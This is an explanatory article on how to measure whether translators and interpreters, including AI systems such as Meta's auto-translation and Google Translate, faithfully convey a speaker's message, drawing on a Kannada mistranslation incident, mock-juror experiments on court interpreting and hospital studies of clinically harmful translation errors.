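# Measuring whether AI intermediaries faithfully convey a speaker's message across languages

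## How a message changes between languages, and why its sender cannot see it

Machine translation turns text or speech from one language into another without a human translator. Readers have long used it to get the gist of foreign web pages. People now also use it to talk to each other, and officials use it to communicate with the public, so an audience may know a speaker only through a machine's translation. It is hard to establish whether that translation carries the speaker's meaning, tone and emphasis, and an incident in India shows why.

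On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of the southern Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message on Facebook and Instagram mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had died the day before. He wrote in Kannada, the state's official language. Meta, which owns both platforms and translates posts automatically, mistranslated the message into English as an announcement of Siddaramaiah's own death. Orie quotes the opening words of the translation in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*: "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." A second fragment described somebody taking darshan (a reverent viewing) of the actress's body and paying last respects.

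Meta apologised on the Thursday and said it had fixed the problem. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, a news-agency report from the same day, attributed the error to the company's AI translation model. On the Friday, a reporter for the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* looked at the post again. The new English version no longer said that Siddaramaiah had died, but it made the actress the mourner, saying that she "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects".

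Siddaramaiah was the principal, the person or body with a message to convey. Meta's system was the intermediary, the human or machine that turns the principal's message (the source) into a version in another language (the rendition). The audience was everyone who read the English version. Usually the principal understands only the source and the audience understands only the rendition, so neither can compare the two. A bilingual bystander can sometimes compare them, but an automatic system usually works without one.

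Facebook's design made matters worse. In a post quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Translation tool incorrectly declares CM Siddaramaiah dead, Meta apologises*, Siddaramaiah complained that Facebook often shows readers the translated version by default. Authors cannot switch it off for their readers. A "See original" option leads back to the Kannada, which is little use to anyone who needs English. His office warned Meta that many readers might not realise they were reading a machine translation, and at least one seems not to have realised. DigitEYE India's fact check, *Siddaramaiah’s tweet on Saroja Devi’s demise translated as he passed away*, found a Facebook user who noticed something was wrong but blamed the chief minister's office, sharing the garbled post with a sarcastic remark that the office needed English teachers.

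The error was unusually easy to catch because many people in Karnataka read both languages, and the English was so broken that even those who do not could suspect a mistake. A fluent translation would not raise that suspicion. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, relays a case from the medical translator Carol Bereuter, who found an AI translation that had changed the Greek letter μ, for micro, to milli, which makes a dose a thousand times too large. Bereuter thinks such mistakes have become much harder to spot now that the text around them reads naturally.

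### Four things that can change

Suppose a landlord leaves a tenant a spoken message that means, in English, "Ms Novak, you must return the keys by Friday."

The simplest kind of change is in propositional content, which is what a message states apart from how the speaker puts it. If the rendition has Monday instead of Friday, Ms Novak will return the keys late. Force is what an utterance does, such as ordering, permitting, promising or warning. "Ms Novak, you can return the keys by Friday" keeps the keys and the day but turns an order into a permission, so Ms Novak may reasonably decide to hold on to them. Register is the level of formality and politeness, and tone is the attitude that comes across with it. "Novak, get those keys back here by Friday" is still an order with the same deadline, but it makes the landlord sound hostile.

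Emphasis is the easiest of the four to lose. Suppose the landlord stressed the word "you" because last time the tenant's brother brought the keys and there was a quarrel. A translation that stresses "Friday" instead has every word right, but it doesn't convey that the tenant should bring the keys in person, so the brother brings them again.

A bad translation can fail in several of these ways at once. Meta's translation changed the content by misstating who had died. It also changed the force by turning a condolence into a death notice, and it put a head of government's formal statement into broken English.

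The most damaging kind of change depends on the type of text. In the 1970s, the German translation scholar Katharina Reiß sorted texts by their main function. Informative texts convey facts, expressive texts put the author's voice and form first, and operative texts try to get the audience to do or believe something. In *Introducing Translation Studies*, Munday (2016) says that a translator of an encyclopedia entry on *Tyrannosaurus rex* should convey the facts and terms and not worry about style. Political speeches and barristers' closing statements are operative, and in these a shift of tone may harm the principal more than a wrong date would. The categories are rough, though, because a text can have more than one function. Munday points out that a company's annual report both informs its directors and tries to persuade shareholders that the company is in good hands, so a translator who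 conveys only the figures loses the persuasive part of the message.

### Slips and drift

Siddaramaiah's office told Meta that its translations from Kannada were "frequently inaccurate" and asked the company to suspend them until they improved. One condolence post is not enough to show that errors are frequent, but the second faulty version on the Friday suggests that the problem was more than the brief issue Meta described.

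Drift is any change in meaning, tone or emphasis between source and rendition, including changes too small for anyone to complain about. Some drift has no consistent direction, making one word too strong and another too weak. Drift that consistently favours or harms one kind of speaker or message is systematic tilt. 404 Media's *Instagram ‘Sincerely Apologizes’ For Inserting ‘Terrorist’ Into Palestinian Bio Translations* describes an example in which Instagram translated user profiles containing the word "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase for "praise be to God" into English that read "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". One group of people was likely to use that combination of words, so the fault affected that group each time.

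An error rate does not show whether the errors mostly go in one direction. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 orders and get the force of 60 wrong. System A softens 30 and hardens 30, while System B softens all 60. Both have an error rate of 6 per cent, but people who speak through System B come across as less firm than they are, and nobody could tell this from a single message. A signed average (softened minus hardened, divided by the total) is zero for A and 6 per cent for B. Being confident of the difference takes a fair amount of text. If softening and hardening were equally likely, six errors would all go in the same direction about one time in 32, or 2 × (1/2)⁶, and at this error rate a checker needs about a hundred orders to collect six errors.

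Small distortions matter more as the volume of translation grows. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, reports that people translate around one trillion words a month with Google's products. The figure is Google's own, since Yao is a vice-president there, and it covers Google Search and the company's camera tools as well as Translate. Much of that text must be menus, homework and language practice rather than messages sent on somebody's behalf. Even so, a fault that distorted one passage in every million words would distort a million passages a month.

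### Two standards of faithfulness

The discussion so far has treated a rendition as faithful if it matches its source. This standard is called equivalence, and for a long time it was almost the definition of translation. Werner Koller, who defends it, holds that every translation should be judged against its source text, whatever the translation's purpose.

In 1978 the German scholar Hans Vermeer proposed a different standard, skopos theory, in which the purpose of a translation decides how the translator should work. Skopos is Greek for aim or purpose. Reiß and Vermeer (2013), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, the English version of their 1984 German book, write the rule as Trl = f(Sk). This means that translation is a function of its skopos, so the right translation of a text changes with the purpose. They add that "the end justifies the means". Schäffner, in *Skopos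 theory*, puts purpose first in the order of priority. Next, the translation must make sense to its intended readers, given what they know. Fidelity comes last, and requires only that some relationship to the source remain. The theory still allows for close translation, because matching the source closely is one of the purposes a translation can have.

Reiß and Vermeer borrow an example in which the two standards favor different translations. A printed German obituary has elaborate conventional wording. A translator who keeps all of it produces an equivalent text, which is good for English readers who want to know what German obituaries are like. But if the family wants to tell friends in Britain about the death, the same translation works badly, because the friends have to find the news among phrases that strike them as odd. A notice in the usual British form would serve the family well,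 though it would fail a line-by-line comparison with the German.

Vermeer argues against equivalence as a general rule because words get their value from their place in a whole language and culture, so a translated text cannot keep all its implications. Reiß and Vermeer suggest that the *Iliad* was for Homer's contemporaries roughly what television soaps are for the public now, and no choice of English words can restore that role. Critics answer that judging a translation by its purpose is too crude. Schäffner cites Andrew Chesterman's point that a translation may achieve its purpose perfectly well and still be poor in its vocabulary, grammar or style.

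A more awkward difficulty in judging whether an intermediary has served a speaker is deciding whose purpose counts. In skopos theory, the client who commissions the translation sets its purpose, and the client need not be the speaker. Munday mentions an election speech that someone translates for analysts abroad. The politician wanted votes, but the analysts want to know what the policies are and how the politician presented them, so a translation that suits them may well leave the rousing parts flat. Siddaramaiah, likewise, commissioned nothing from Meta. Fitness for purpose protects a speaker only if the purpose is the speaker's own, so the second standard is best read in that narrower sense. Christiane Nord, who translated Reiß and Vermeer's book into English, partly addresses this problem by pairing function with loyalty, which a translator owes to the author as well as to the commissioner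 and the audience.

Reiß and Vermeer also suggest that a translation has succeeded, at least provisionally, as long as nobody protests. This test is sensible for people who can answer each other, but it fails when neither side knows there is anything to protest. By this test, Meta's rendition was a success until someone who could tell it was wrong saw it. Reiß and Vermeer concede a similar point when they write that if no reaction can reach the producer, it is impossible to decide whether the action succeeded.

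### Three ways to measure

Since silence proves so little, researchers have to go looking for changes. They can compare texts, count errors or test how audiences respond.

Comparing texts means checking the rendition against the source or against a reference translation, a human version that the researchers trust. The judge may be a bilingual person or a program (an automatic metric). Back-translation, which turns the rendition back into the source language, lets the principal check it too. The condolence post shows how a program that only looked for shared words would miss an error. A correct English version might read: "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah took darshan of the earthly body of the multilingual star, senior actress B. Sarojadevi, who passed away yesterday, and paid his last respects." Meta's first rendition had 22 words, and all of them appear in that sentence, apart from a possible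 difference in a possessive ending. The false report of a death came entirely from the word order and the loss of four small words.

To count errors, an expert marks each mistake in the rendition, usually with a weight for its severity, as in the widely used scheme MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Without weights, the condolence post would have only an error or two in 22 words, which would understate how serious the mistake was. Most errors are minor. Colliander reports a study by John Zimmerman, whose non-profit organisation translates Wikipedia with AI. Across 119 articles, its translators changed 27 per cent of the machine's text before publication, but only 5 to 6 per cent of the errors altered the meaning of the original. An error total also omits the direction of each mistake, so Systems A and B would score the same unless the experts recorded it.

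Both of these methods mostly measure equivalence. Audience tests come closer to measuring fitness for purpose, because they measure the message's effect on its recipients. Researchers can give the source to one group and the rendition to another, then ask both groups the same questions, such as who died, what the writer wants and how competent the writer seems. Asking who died would have immediately exposed the error in Meta's rendition, without anyone comparing the texts. Asking about competence would have detected the harm behind the joke about English teachers, which an error count does not measure.

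An audience test cannot show which words caused a reaction, and its results can mislead. Two audiences from different cultures may react differently to closely equivalent texts through no fault of the intermediary. A rendition may also get the response the principal hoped for because it adds a claim the principal never made.

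## Interpreted testimony and what mock jurors make of it

A witness who testifies through a court interpreter has little control over the jury's impression, because jurors decide whether to believe the witness from the interpreter's English words. The interpretation is also hard to check afterwards, because American courts transcribe interpreted testimony only in English. Taiwan's court transcripts also leave out the original testimony. *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions* (Tang, 2023) describes a case in which an applicant asked a Taipei court for the recording of a hearing to check the interpretation of a witness. The court refused in 2022 because the applicant had not specified what the transcript left out. But nobody could have found an omission by reading the transcript, because it contained only the interpreter's version.

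### What court interpreters change

Susan Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* draws on seven months in American courts and 114 hours of tape, all from proceedings with Spanish interpreters. The interpreters made witnesses' answers and lawyers' questions harsher or softer, mostly without noticing. Sandra Hale repeats a typical example in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*. A lawyer asked a defendant what kind of house it was, and the defendant replied in Spanish, "It's a small house." The interpreter told the court, "Well, it's a small house." The added "well" leaves the fact unchanged but makes the defendant sound less sure of it. In the testimony of 27 witnesses, Berk-Seligson found that the six interpreters tended to add hedges (words that soften a claim or suggest doubt), hesitations and polite forms of address.

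Lawyers are principals too, and interpreters often change the force of their questions. In cross-examination, a leading question such as "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" pushes the witness towards one answer. One interpreter turned this question into the Spanish for "Did you make a report about this incident?", which is neutral. Berk-Seligson checked 504 leading questions translated by one interpreter and judged half of them inaccurate in this sense. In Australia, Hale examined 1,957 questions and 13 interpreters, who dropped tags such as "did you not?" 52 per cent of the time.

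Dropping a tag sometimes makes a translation more faithful, though. Hale points out that English speakers sometimes use a tag sarcastically, and a Spanish tag would turn the sarcasm into a real question. Starting the Spanish sentence with *así que* ("so") keeps more of the original force. A program that only counted missing tags would rate the better translation as worse.

Hale also compared 1,379 answers from Spanish-speaking witnesses with their English renditions. As a group, the interpreters added hesitations and grammatical errors but removed repetitions, fillers and hedges. But individual interpreters varied: some consistently made witnesses sound more hesitant, some consistently made them sound more fluent, and others did both without any pattern. These habits would partly cancel out when interpreters are pooled, but a witness usually has only one interpreter and gets the full effect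 of that person's habits.

### How a matched-guise experiment works

Comparing transcripts shows that an interpreter added "well" but not whether a jury would care. To find out, Berk-Seligson ran matched-guise experiments, in which listeners rate the same speaker in versions that differ in one feature of speech. Such an experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher takes one Spanish testimony and writes two English interpretations of it. Both give the same facts in the same order, but one keeps every "sir" that the witness used, for example, and the other leaves them all out.
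2. The same people record both versions, so that voice, accent and pace stay as constant as possible.
3. Separate groups of mock jurors (volunteers who play the part of a jury) each listen to one version. Since they never hear the other, they are unlikely to guess what the researcher is testing.
4. The listeners rate the witness, and the researcher compares the average ratings of the two groups.

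If researchers randomly assign mock jurors to hear different versions and the groups are reasonably large, the altered feature is the most likely cause of any clear difference between the groups.

Berk-Seligson followed up research on witnesses who testified in English. In the 1970s William O'Barr and colleagues at Duke University noticed that witnesses of low social status often used hedges, hesitations, very polite forms and intensifiers such as "surely". They called this the powerless style. When they played mock jurors the same testimony with and without these features, the jurors thought the witness was more competent, intelligent and trustworthy without them.

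*The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) tested one of these features in interpreted testimony. The Spanish testimony contained polite forms of address, which one English version kept and the other omitted. Listeners as a whole rated the witness higher on all four scales (convincingness, competence, intelligence and trustworthiness) when they heard the polite version, whereas the powerless label would suggest lower ratings.

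Berk-Seligson's other experiments gave mixed results too. According to Tang, a very formal English rendition raised all four ratings, whereas O'Barr's listeners had marked down witnesses whose English was overly correct. As O'Barr would have predicted, listeners judged the witness more negatively when the interpreter kept the hedges. Passive constructions in the English generally made witnesses seem less intelligent or less trustworthy.

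The listeners who knew Spanish reacted differently. Politeness raised their ratings for competence and intelligence but not for convincingness or trustworthiness, and hedging made no significant difference. Berk-Seligson suggested that Spanish-speaking cultures accept hedging more readily. Hale's simpler explanation is that these listeners may have ignored the English and judged the Spanish, which was the same in both versions. Hale also suspects that they noticed the missing polite forms and marked down the interpreter's competence rather than the witness's. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the Spanish speakers heard both languages.

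Grabau and Gibbons (1996) present these findings to judges and lawyers in *Protecting the rights of linguistic minorities*. They complain that judges often accept any bilingual person as an interpreter, even a helpful courtroom spectator. In extracts that appear in the Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures*, they list six ways in which an interpreter can colour testimony and argue that even minor errors may affect how a judge or juror sees a witness. They recommend professional certification and proper training, which they expect to remove or reduce most of the problems.

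The evidence supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. The interpreters in the question studies worked in the United States and Australia, where interpreters generally have to pass an examination, but they had trouble with about half of the tags and other leading forms. Few had formal training, so training might help more than certification has, but Hale found very little research on its effects.

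### From ratings to verdicts

Jurors can find a witness a little less competent without changing their verdict, so Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, asked Hispanic jurors for verdicts as well as impressions. The jurors heard a prosecution witness testify either in English or in Spanish with an English interpretation. Among those who heard interpreted testimony, 47 per cent convicted the defendant when the testimony had no hedges or hesitations, compared with 34 per cent when it did.

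The witness who hedged was testifying for the prosecution, so jurors who doubted him were less willing to convict the defendant. The lower conviction rate therefore doesn't mean that hedging helped the witness. The defendant hadn't spoken, but an interpreter who removed the witness's hedges might have made a conviction more likely.

However, the researchers varied how the witness himself spoke, and most of the jurors knew Spanish well enough to follow him without the interpreter. The experiment therefore shows that hedging can affect a verdict, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when only the interpreter hedges. The effect also depended on the jurors' dominant language, so a jury with a different mix of languages might show a larger gap than the average of 13 percentage points, or no gap.

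Measuring verdicts also requires many jurors. A standard calculation suggests that a researcher would need about 220 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 47 and 34 per cent. With ratings, about 63 per group are enough to detect a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation. This is a good practical reason to use ratings, even though the link from ratings to verdicts is uncertain.

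Tang's experiment in Taiwan isolates the interpreter's effect more cleanly. Since 2023, panels of six citizens and three professional judges have tried the most serious crimes there, and the citizens help decide the sentence. Tang played two groups different recordings of a mock trial. The interpreter used many features of powerless speech in the first group's recording and none in the second's. The first group rated the defendant less trustworthy and less convincing, and on average recommended a harsher sentence. Across all participants, those who rated the defendant lower on these two traits tended to recommend longer sentences.

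In interviews afterwards, both groups were generally satisfied with the interpreter. Those who had heard the smooth version said that a court interpreter should be emotionally neutral, while those who had heard the hesitant version praised the interpreter for faithfully conveying the defendant's emotions. The participants could not judge the interpretation against the original testimony because they did not understand it, and Tang concludes that they trusted the interpreter because they trusted the courts. Asking them whether the interpretation seemed good would not have revealed any problem, though the two groups did rate the defendant differently.

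Word choice can have a similar effect. Tang describes two experiments by the Japanese researcher Mizuno, whose mock lay judges also heard different renditions of a defendant's words. In one, most of them thought the defendant more guilty when the interpreter used words with incriminating overtones instead of neutral ones. In the other, Mizuno adapted the wording to Japanese expectations about how a person expresses remorse, and the listeners were more inclined to believe the defendant was remorseful. The second result makes the interpreter's faithfulness hard to judge, because the adapted version was arguably more faithful if the defendant was sorry and had said so in a way that Japanese listeners would miss, but otherwise it invented a mitigating circumstance.

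### Which version is faithful?

A higher rating from mock jurors does not mean a more faithful translation. In Berk-Seligson's politeness experiment, they gave higher ratings to the version that kept the witness's polite forms, but in the hedging experiment they gave lower ratings to the version that kept the witness's hedges.

In a 2004 study, Hale used the original testimony as a baseline. Spanish speakers rated the testimony of four witnesses in Spanish. English speakers rated three English versions: what the court interpreters had said, a polished version without powerless features, and a version that matched the witness's style as closely as possible, including hesitations and mistakes. The polished version scored significantly higher than all the others on credibility, competence and intelligence. The closely matched version received almost the same ratings as the Spanish original.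 Three of the four court interpreters had made their witness look better, and one had made the witness look worse.

In this design, the best rendition is the one whose ratings are closest to the source's, and a rating that is too high counts as an error just as much as one that is too low. The design therefore measures fidelity, which the two-version experiment does not. It also shows whether an interpreter makes witnesses come across better or worse than they do in the source.

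The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. Bilinguals rated the Spanish and law students rated the English, so a difference between the groups could have hidden or produced a difference between the versions. Similar averages from small groups are also weak evidence that two versions have the same effect. Hale calls for larger samples and other languages. In *Book Review*, Angermeyer (2005) reviews the book in which Hale published the study and criticises the book's quantitative claims more generally for lacking significance tests.

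Angermeyer also objects to the goal of copying a witness's style. People who speak in a powerless style seem less credible because listeners hold stereotypes about that style, and this impression is not evidence of whether they are honest. If an interpreter copies the style, including grammatical errors, the witness faces the same prejudice in a second language. Angermeyer adds that interpreters would need an unrealistic knowledge of social variation in both languages, and might fall back on their own stereotypes.

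Hale holds that the listener should perceive the message and its author the way a listener to the original would, as nearly as possible. On this view, an interpreter who makes a hesitant witness sound confident has tampered with the evidence, even if the interpreter meant well. The disagreement is over whether the court is entitled to hear the hesitation. It probably is in an adversarial trial, where helping one witness hurts someone else, as with the prosecution witness above. Angermeyer's point about stereotypes still matters for measurement, because if Spanish and English listeners hold different stereotypes, an interpreter could match the ratings only by changing the style.

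It is also unclear how closely a speaker's style can be copied. Tang reports a 2011 study by Lee, who gave material from real court proceedings to a group of interpreters and a group of translators. The interpreters mostly lost the repetitions, false starts and slang. The translators, who had time to think, did better, but when they tried to reproduce ungrammatical speech, they exaggerated it and the results were awkward.

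### Why the results vary

Listeners also respond to things other than the translation, such as the interpreter's accent. Hale and two colleagues tested this with 224 mock jurors in Western Sydney. They scripted accurate renditions of testimony from Arabic, Mandarin and Spanish, which interpreters read either with or without a foreign accent. When the interpreter had an accent, the jurors rated the witness as more credible, honest, trustworthy and persuasive, and were less likely to convict. Earlier research on witnesses' own accents had found that some accents worked against the witness. The researchers thought the difference might be due to their sample, because 64 per cent of the jurors were bilingual and may have had accents themselves.

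The timing of interpretation can also matter. Hale, Martschuk and colleagues, in *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, showed a simulated trial to 447 mock jurors. For some jurors, an actor stood beside the defendant and interpreted after each answer. For the others, the actor delivered the same scripted interpretation out of sight while the defendant spoke. Jurors who saw the interpreter reported that they were less likely to convict. Because the wording was identical, a researcher who saw only the ratings could have mistaken an effect of the staging for an effect of the translation.

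Studies also disagree on whether interpretation itself changes how jurors perceive a speaker. In the thesis *Mock jurors’ perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* (2022), two experiments with 302 and 464 participants found that even verbatim interpretation changed how listeners saw young witnesses. Another thesis, *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else*, used video of an adult defendant and did not find the predicted change in jurors' perceptions. The two theses differ in the speaker's age, the setting and the recordings, any of which might explain the disagreement.

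Adding more listeners won't settle such conflicts, so experimenters would do better to spread the same number of listeners over many testimonies and speakers. If 500 people hear one recording, the researcher has still tested only one testimony and one set of voices. The accent study used four interpreters, and one likeable voice among them could have shifted the result.

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and often they hear about ten minutes of audio and then answer alone. Real jurors sit through days of evidence and argue with each other, which might weaken or reinforce a first impression. Hale's research group later staged 12 more realistic mock trials, each lasting about an hour and followed by deliberation. Eight of the trials used working interpreters, whom independent assessors scored out of 100. The Mandarin interpreters averaged 75 and the Spanish interpreters 64, yet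 jurors had more doubts about the accuracy of the Mandarin interpretation. This gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for how well the interpreters spoke English, which was the part of their work that jurors had judged.

These are good reasons not to treat a rating as a score for accuracy or use it to predict verdicts. The method is still useful because it can detect changes that a comparison of propositional content would miss. If an interpreter renders "It's a small house" as "Well, it's a small house," a checker looking for factual errors or omissions would find none. But if the interpreter adds fifty such hedges in an afternoon, the jury may lose confidence in the witness. Transcript comparison can show how often an interpreter makes a change and in which direction, and a matched-guise experiment can estimate how much the change matters to listeners.

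As of December 2026, no published experiment of this kind from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used AI renditions, although a team at the University of Surrey has tested machine interpreters in a mock trial. Machines would remove some of the practical difficulties, because a synthetic voice can read two versions with the same accent and pace, and preparing fifty testimonies instead of one would add little expense. The experiment would need at least three groups of raters, one each for the original, the machine's rendition, and a human rendition that keeps the speaker's style. If a system routinely removed hesitations, every hesitant witness who used it would sound surer than they were, including those whose hesitation was the best sign that they were guessing.

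## Hospital interpreting and errors counted by clinical consequence

Medical researchers count an interpreter's errors, much as Berk-Seligson and Hale did in court, and then assess what each one could do to the patient. In a hospital, the worst errors are those that could lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. An added "well", which can make a witness sound unsure, is unlikely to hurt a patient.

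### From counting errors to judging harm

The basic error categories come from research on simultaneous interpreters, who talk while the speaker is still talking. Barik (1971), in *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation*, sorted their departures from the source into omissions, additions and substitutions, and graded the substitutions from mild changes of meaning or phrasing to gross ones. These grades measure linguistic distance, or how far the rendition is from what the speaker said.

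According to Korpal (2012), Barik let interpreters drop only connectives, articles, and fillers or hedges such as "well" and "you see". Allowing this makes sense at a conference, but mock jurors respond to those words.

Glenn Flores, an American paediatrician, and several colleagues brought error counting into hospitals. They recorded and transcribed visits by Spanish-speaking families, marked every departure from what the doctor or parent had said, and judged whether each one could affect the child's diagnosis or treatment. They added two categories to Barik's three: editorial comments, in which interpreters give their own views, and false fluency, the use of a wrong or invented word. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of an interpreter who says "ear-o" instead of *oreja*, the Spanish word for ear.

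In their first study, published in *Pediatrics* in 2003, Flores and colleagues found 396 interpreting errors in 13 visits, about 31 per visit. They judged that 63 per cent of the errors had potential clinical consequences. The share was 53 per cent for errors by the hospital's own interpreters and 77 per cent for errors by untrained ones, who included an 11-year-old sibling. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears.

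The second study, from 2012, covered 57 visits to two paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. KFF Health News reports 1,884 errors, of which 18 per cent had potential consequences. That is an average of 33 errors per visit, six of them potentially harmful. A literature review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, gives the share of errors with potential consequences by type of interpreter. It was 12 per cent for professionals. For untrained interpreters it was 22 per cent, no better than the 20 per cent when there was no interpreter and people got by in a language they spoke poorly.

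Among professional interpreters, 2 per cent of errors had potential clinical consequences when the interpreter had more than 100 hours of training, compared with 12 per cent when the interpreter had less. This is better evidence for training than anything in the courtroom research, although training was not randomly assigned, and the interpreters who sought more of it may have been better to begin with.

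The percentage of errors that are dangerous can mislead, however, so it is safer to compare the number of dangerous errors per visit. An interpreter who makes 10 errors in a visit, two of them dangerous, has a rate of 20 per cent. One who makes 50 errors, five of them dangerous, has a rate of only 10 per cent but puts the patient at greater risk.

### Why a small change can be worse than a large one

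Severity schemes such as MQM and NTR also give some errors more weight than others, but a language expert usually sets the weight, and a clinician can judge the same words very differently.

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, quote a doctor's instruction on when to take a medicine: "Every morning even if you don't have a headache." After translation into another language and back into English, it became "If you don't have a headache every morning." The only word missing is "even", but the patient would no longer know to take the medicine every day. In the same study, "cyst" became "swelling" throughout a passage about knee pain. The translation was inaccurate, but the clinician who reviewed it saw no danger because a cyst usually looks and feels like a swelling.

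Softened warnings are harder to score. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, asked translators to rate errors in the translated instructions that families take home from hospital. One instruction told parents to call the doctor in case of "lethargy", which was translated as "excessive sleeping". The error scored 4 on a scale where 1 means harm to the patient and 5 means no effect, so it did not count as clinically impactful. But doctors who call a child lethargic usually mean limp or difficult to wake, and nearly any child with a fever sleeps a lot, so some parents who read "excessive sleeping" would wait when they should call.

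The score is defensible for a single phrase, because most families would come to no harm. But if a system regularly softened warnings, each instance would score 4 and the count of impactful errors would stay at zero. To detect the pattern, raters would also need to record the direction of minor errors, such as whether they soften a warning.

### Tests of AI translation

Martos and colleagues split 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024 into 148 passages. A Microsoft translation system and professional translators each translated the passages into four languages. Other professional translators then scored both versions without knowing which was which, and paediatricians settled the cases where these raters were unsure about the clinical effect. The table shows how often the raters found at least one clinically impactful error.

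| Language | Passages, machine | Passages, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The comparison in the Spanish row depends on whether passages or whole instructions are counted. The machine and the professionals each had errors in 10 passages, but the machine's were in eight instructions and the professionals' in four. With only 34 instructions, that difference could easily be chance. Still, families get the whole document, so the figures for whole instructions are closer to the risk they face.

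The Microsoft system was a neural machine translation model, a type built only for translation. The hospital preferred it partly because staff feared that a large language model would make things up. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that choice. In the study, ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated four emergency-department instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found five potentially harmful errors, none of them in ChatGPT-4's output.

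The average quality scores in that study were close: 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. A hospital that looked only at these averages could have thought the three tools were about equally safe. ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors, but this is limited evidence of safety because it produced only 12 translations. Even if each translation had a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, a set of 12 would contain no harmful ones about 7 per cent of the time. The study also tested the public versions from September 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced.

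Feinberg and colleagues tested spoken translation using 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients, including every "um" and false start. In early 2026, an investigator read the passages aloud to Google Translate's voice mode, which translated them into Amharic, Arabic, Burmese, Spanish, Swahili and Vietnamese. Human interpreters, apparently one for most languages, worked from the original recordings. Professional translators put all the results back into English, and two researchers compared them with the source. A clinician who did not know whether a human or Google Translate had produced each version then judged whether the discrepancies mattered medically.

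The clinician judged 28 of the 84 machine renditions clinically wrong (33 per cent), seven times as many as the interpreters' four out of 84 (5 per cent). The machine's rate was 14 per cent for Spanish and Vietnamese and 43 per cent for the other four languages. When the researchers looked only at the wording, the machine had less than twice as many wrong renditions as the interpreters (28 compared with 17). The Amharic interpreter accounted for nine of the 17, but only three of that interpreter's renditions were clinically wrong.

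### How far raters agree about harm

"Potential consequences" are predictions, since none of these researchers tracked what happened to the patients afterwards. Such predictions depend on who makes them and on the threshold for harm. Flores and colleagues put the share of consequential errors at 63 per cent in one study and 18 per cent in the next. In another emergency department, the raters in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* considered about half of all errors important. That paper suggests that the two Flores studies differ because they involved different kinds of untrained interpreters. This can't fully explain the difference, because the share for professional interpreters also fell, from 53 to 12 per cent. The raters may have applied a different standard, or errors in an outpatient clinic may matter more than errors in an emergency department.

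Studies of AI translation disagree just as widely. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on discharge instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Russian was the weakest language, and according to the review *Beyond translation*, up to 6 per cent of the instruction sets had potentially harmful errors. In Seattle, the professional translators did best in Spanish, but 12 per cent of their Spanish instructions had impactful errors. That rate is probably higher because the Seattle raters counted any error that might delay care, rather than because the professionals were more dangerous than Google Translate. An error rate from one hospital is therefore little use as a benchmark for another, and the most informative comparison is between two versions scored by the same raters.

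Feinberg and colleagues partly lost that advantage. The two researchers first both coded 20 of the 168 renditions and reported a kappa of 0.85, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. They also reported four disagreements, which would mean 80 per cent raw agreement, and an ordinary kappa cannot be higher than raw agreement. They may have used a weighted kappa or made several judgements per rendition. More importantly, one researcher then reviewed the machine's renditions and the other reviewed the interpreters'. The clinician saw only the renditions that the researchers had marked as partly or totally wrong, so if one researcher was stricter, the final error rates would reflect it. A difference in strictness could explain some of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent, but probably not all of it.

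In 2026 research described by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, automatic metrics and clinicians gave conflicting assessments of AI-translated Spanish discharge instructions.

An audience test would replace some of this guesswork. Parents would read either the English or the translation, then say whether they would call the doctor about a child who had slept all afternoon and was hard to wake. If fewer readers of the translation said they would call, "excessive sleeping" would count as a serious error, whatever the raters thought.

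### Errors that nobody notices

Severity scores also give little indication of whether a patient would spot the mistake. Martos and colleagues report that one rendition told a family to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English had "changes in sensation". That scored 2, for impaired care, but any reader can see that something is wrong and ask. In another case, the English text of an asthma plan said that a child in the "yellow zone", who does not feel well, needs to take rescue and controller medicines. The rendition kept the description of the yellow zone but left out the medicines. The remaining text looks normal, so a parent would have no reason to ask what was missing. Engineers who study how machines fail often rate both how serious a fault is and how easily someone could detect it, and medical raters could do the same.

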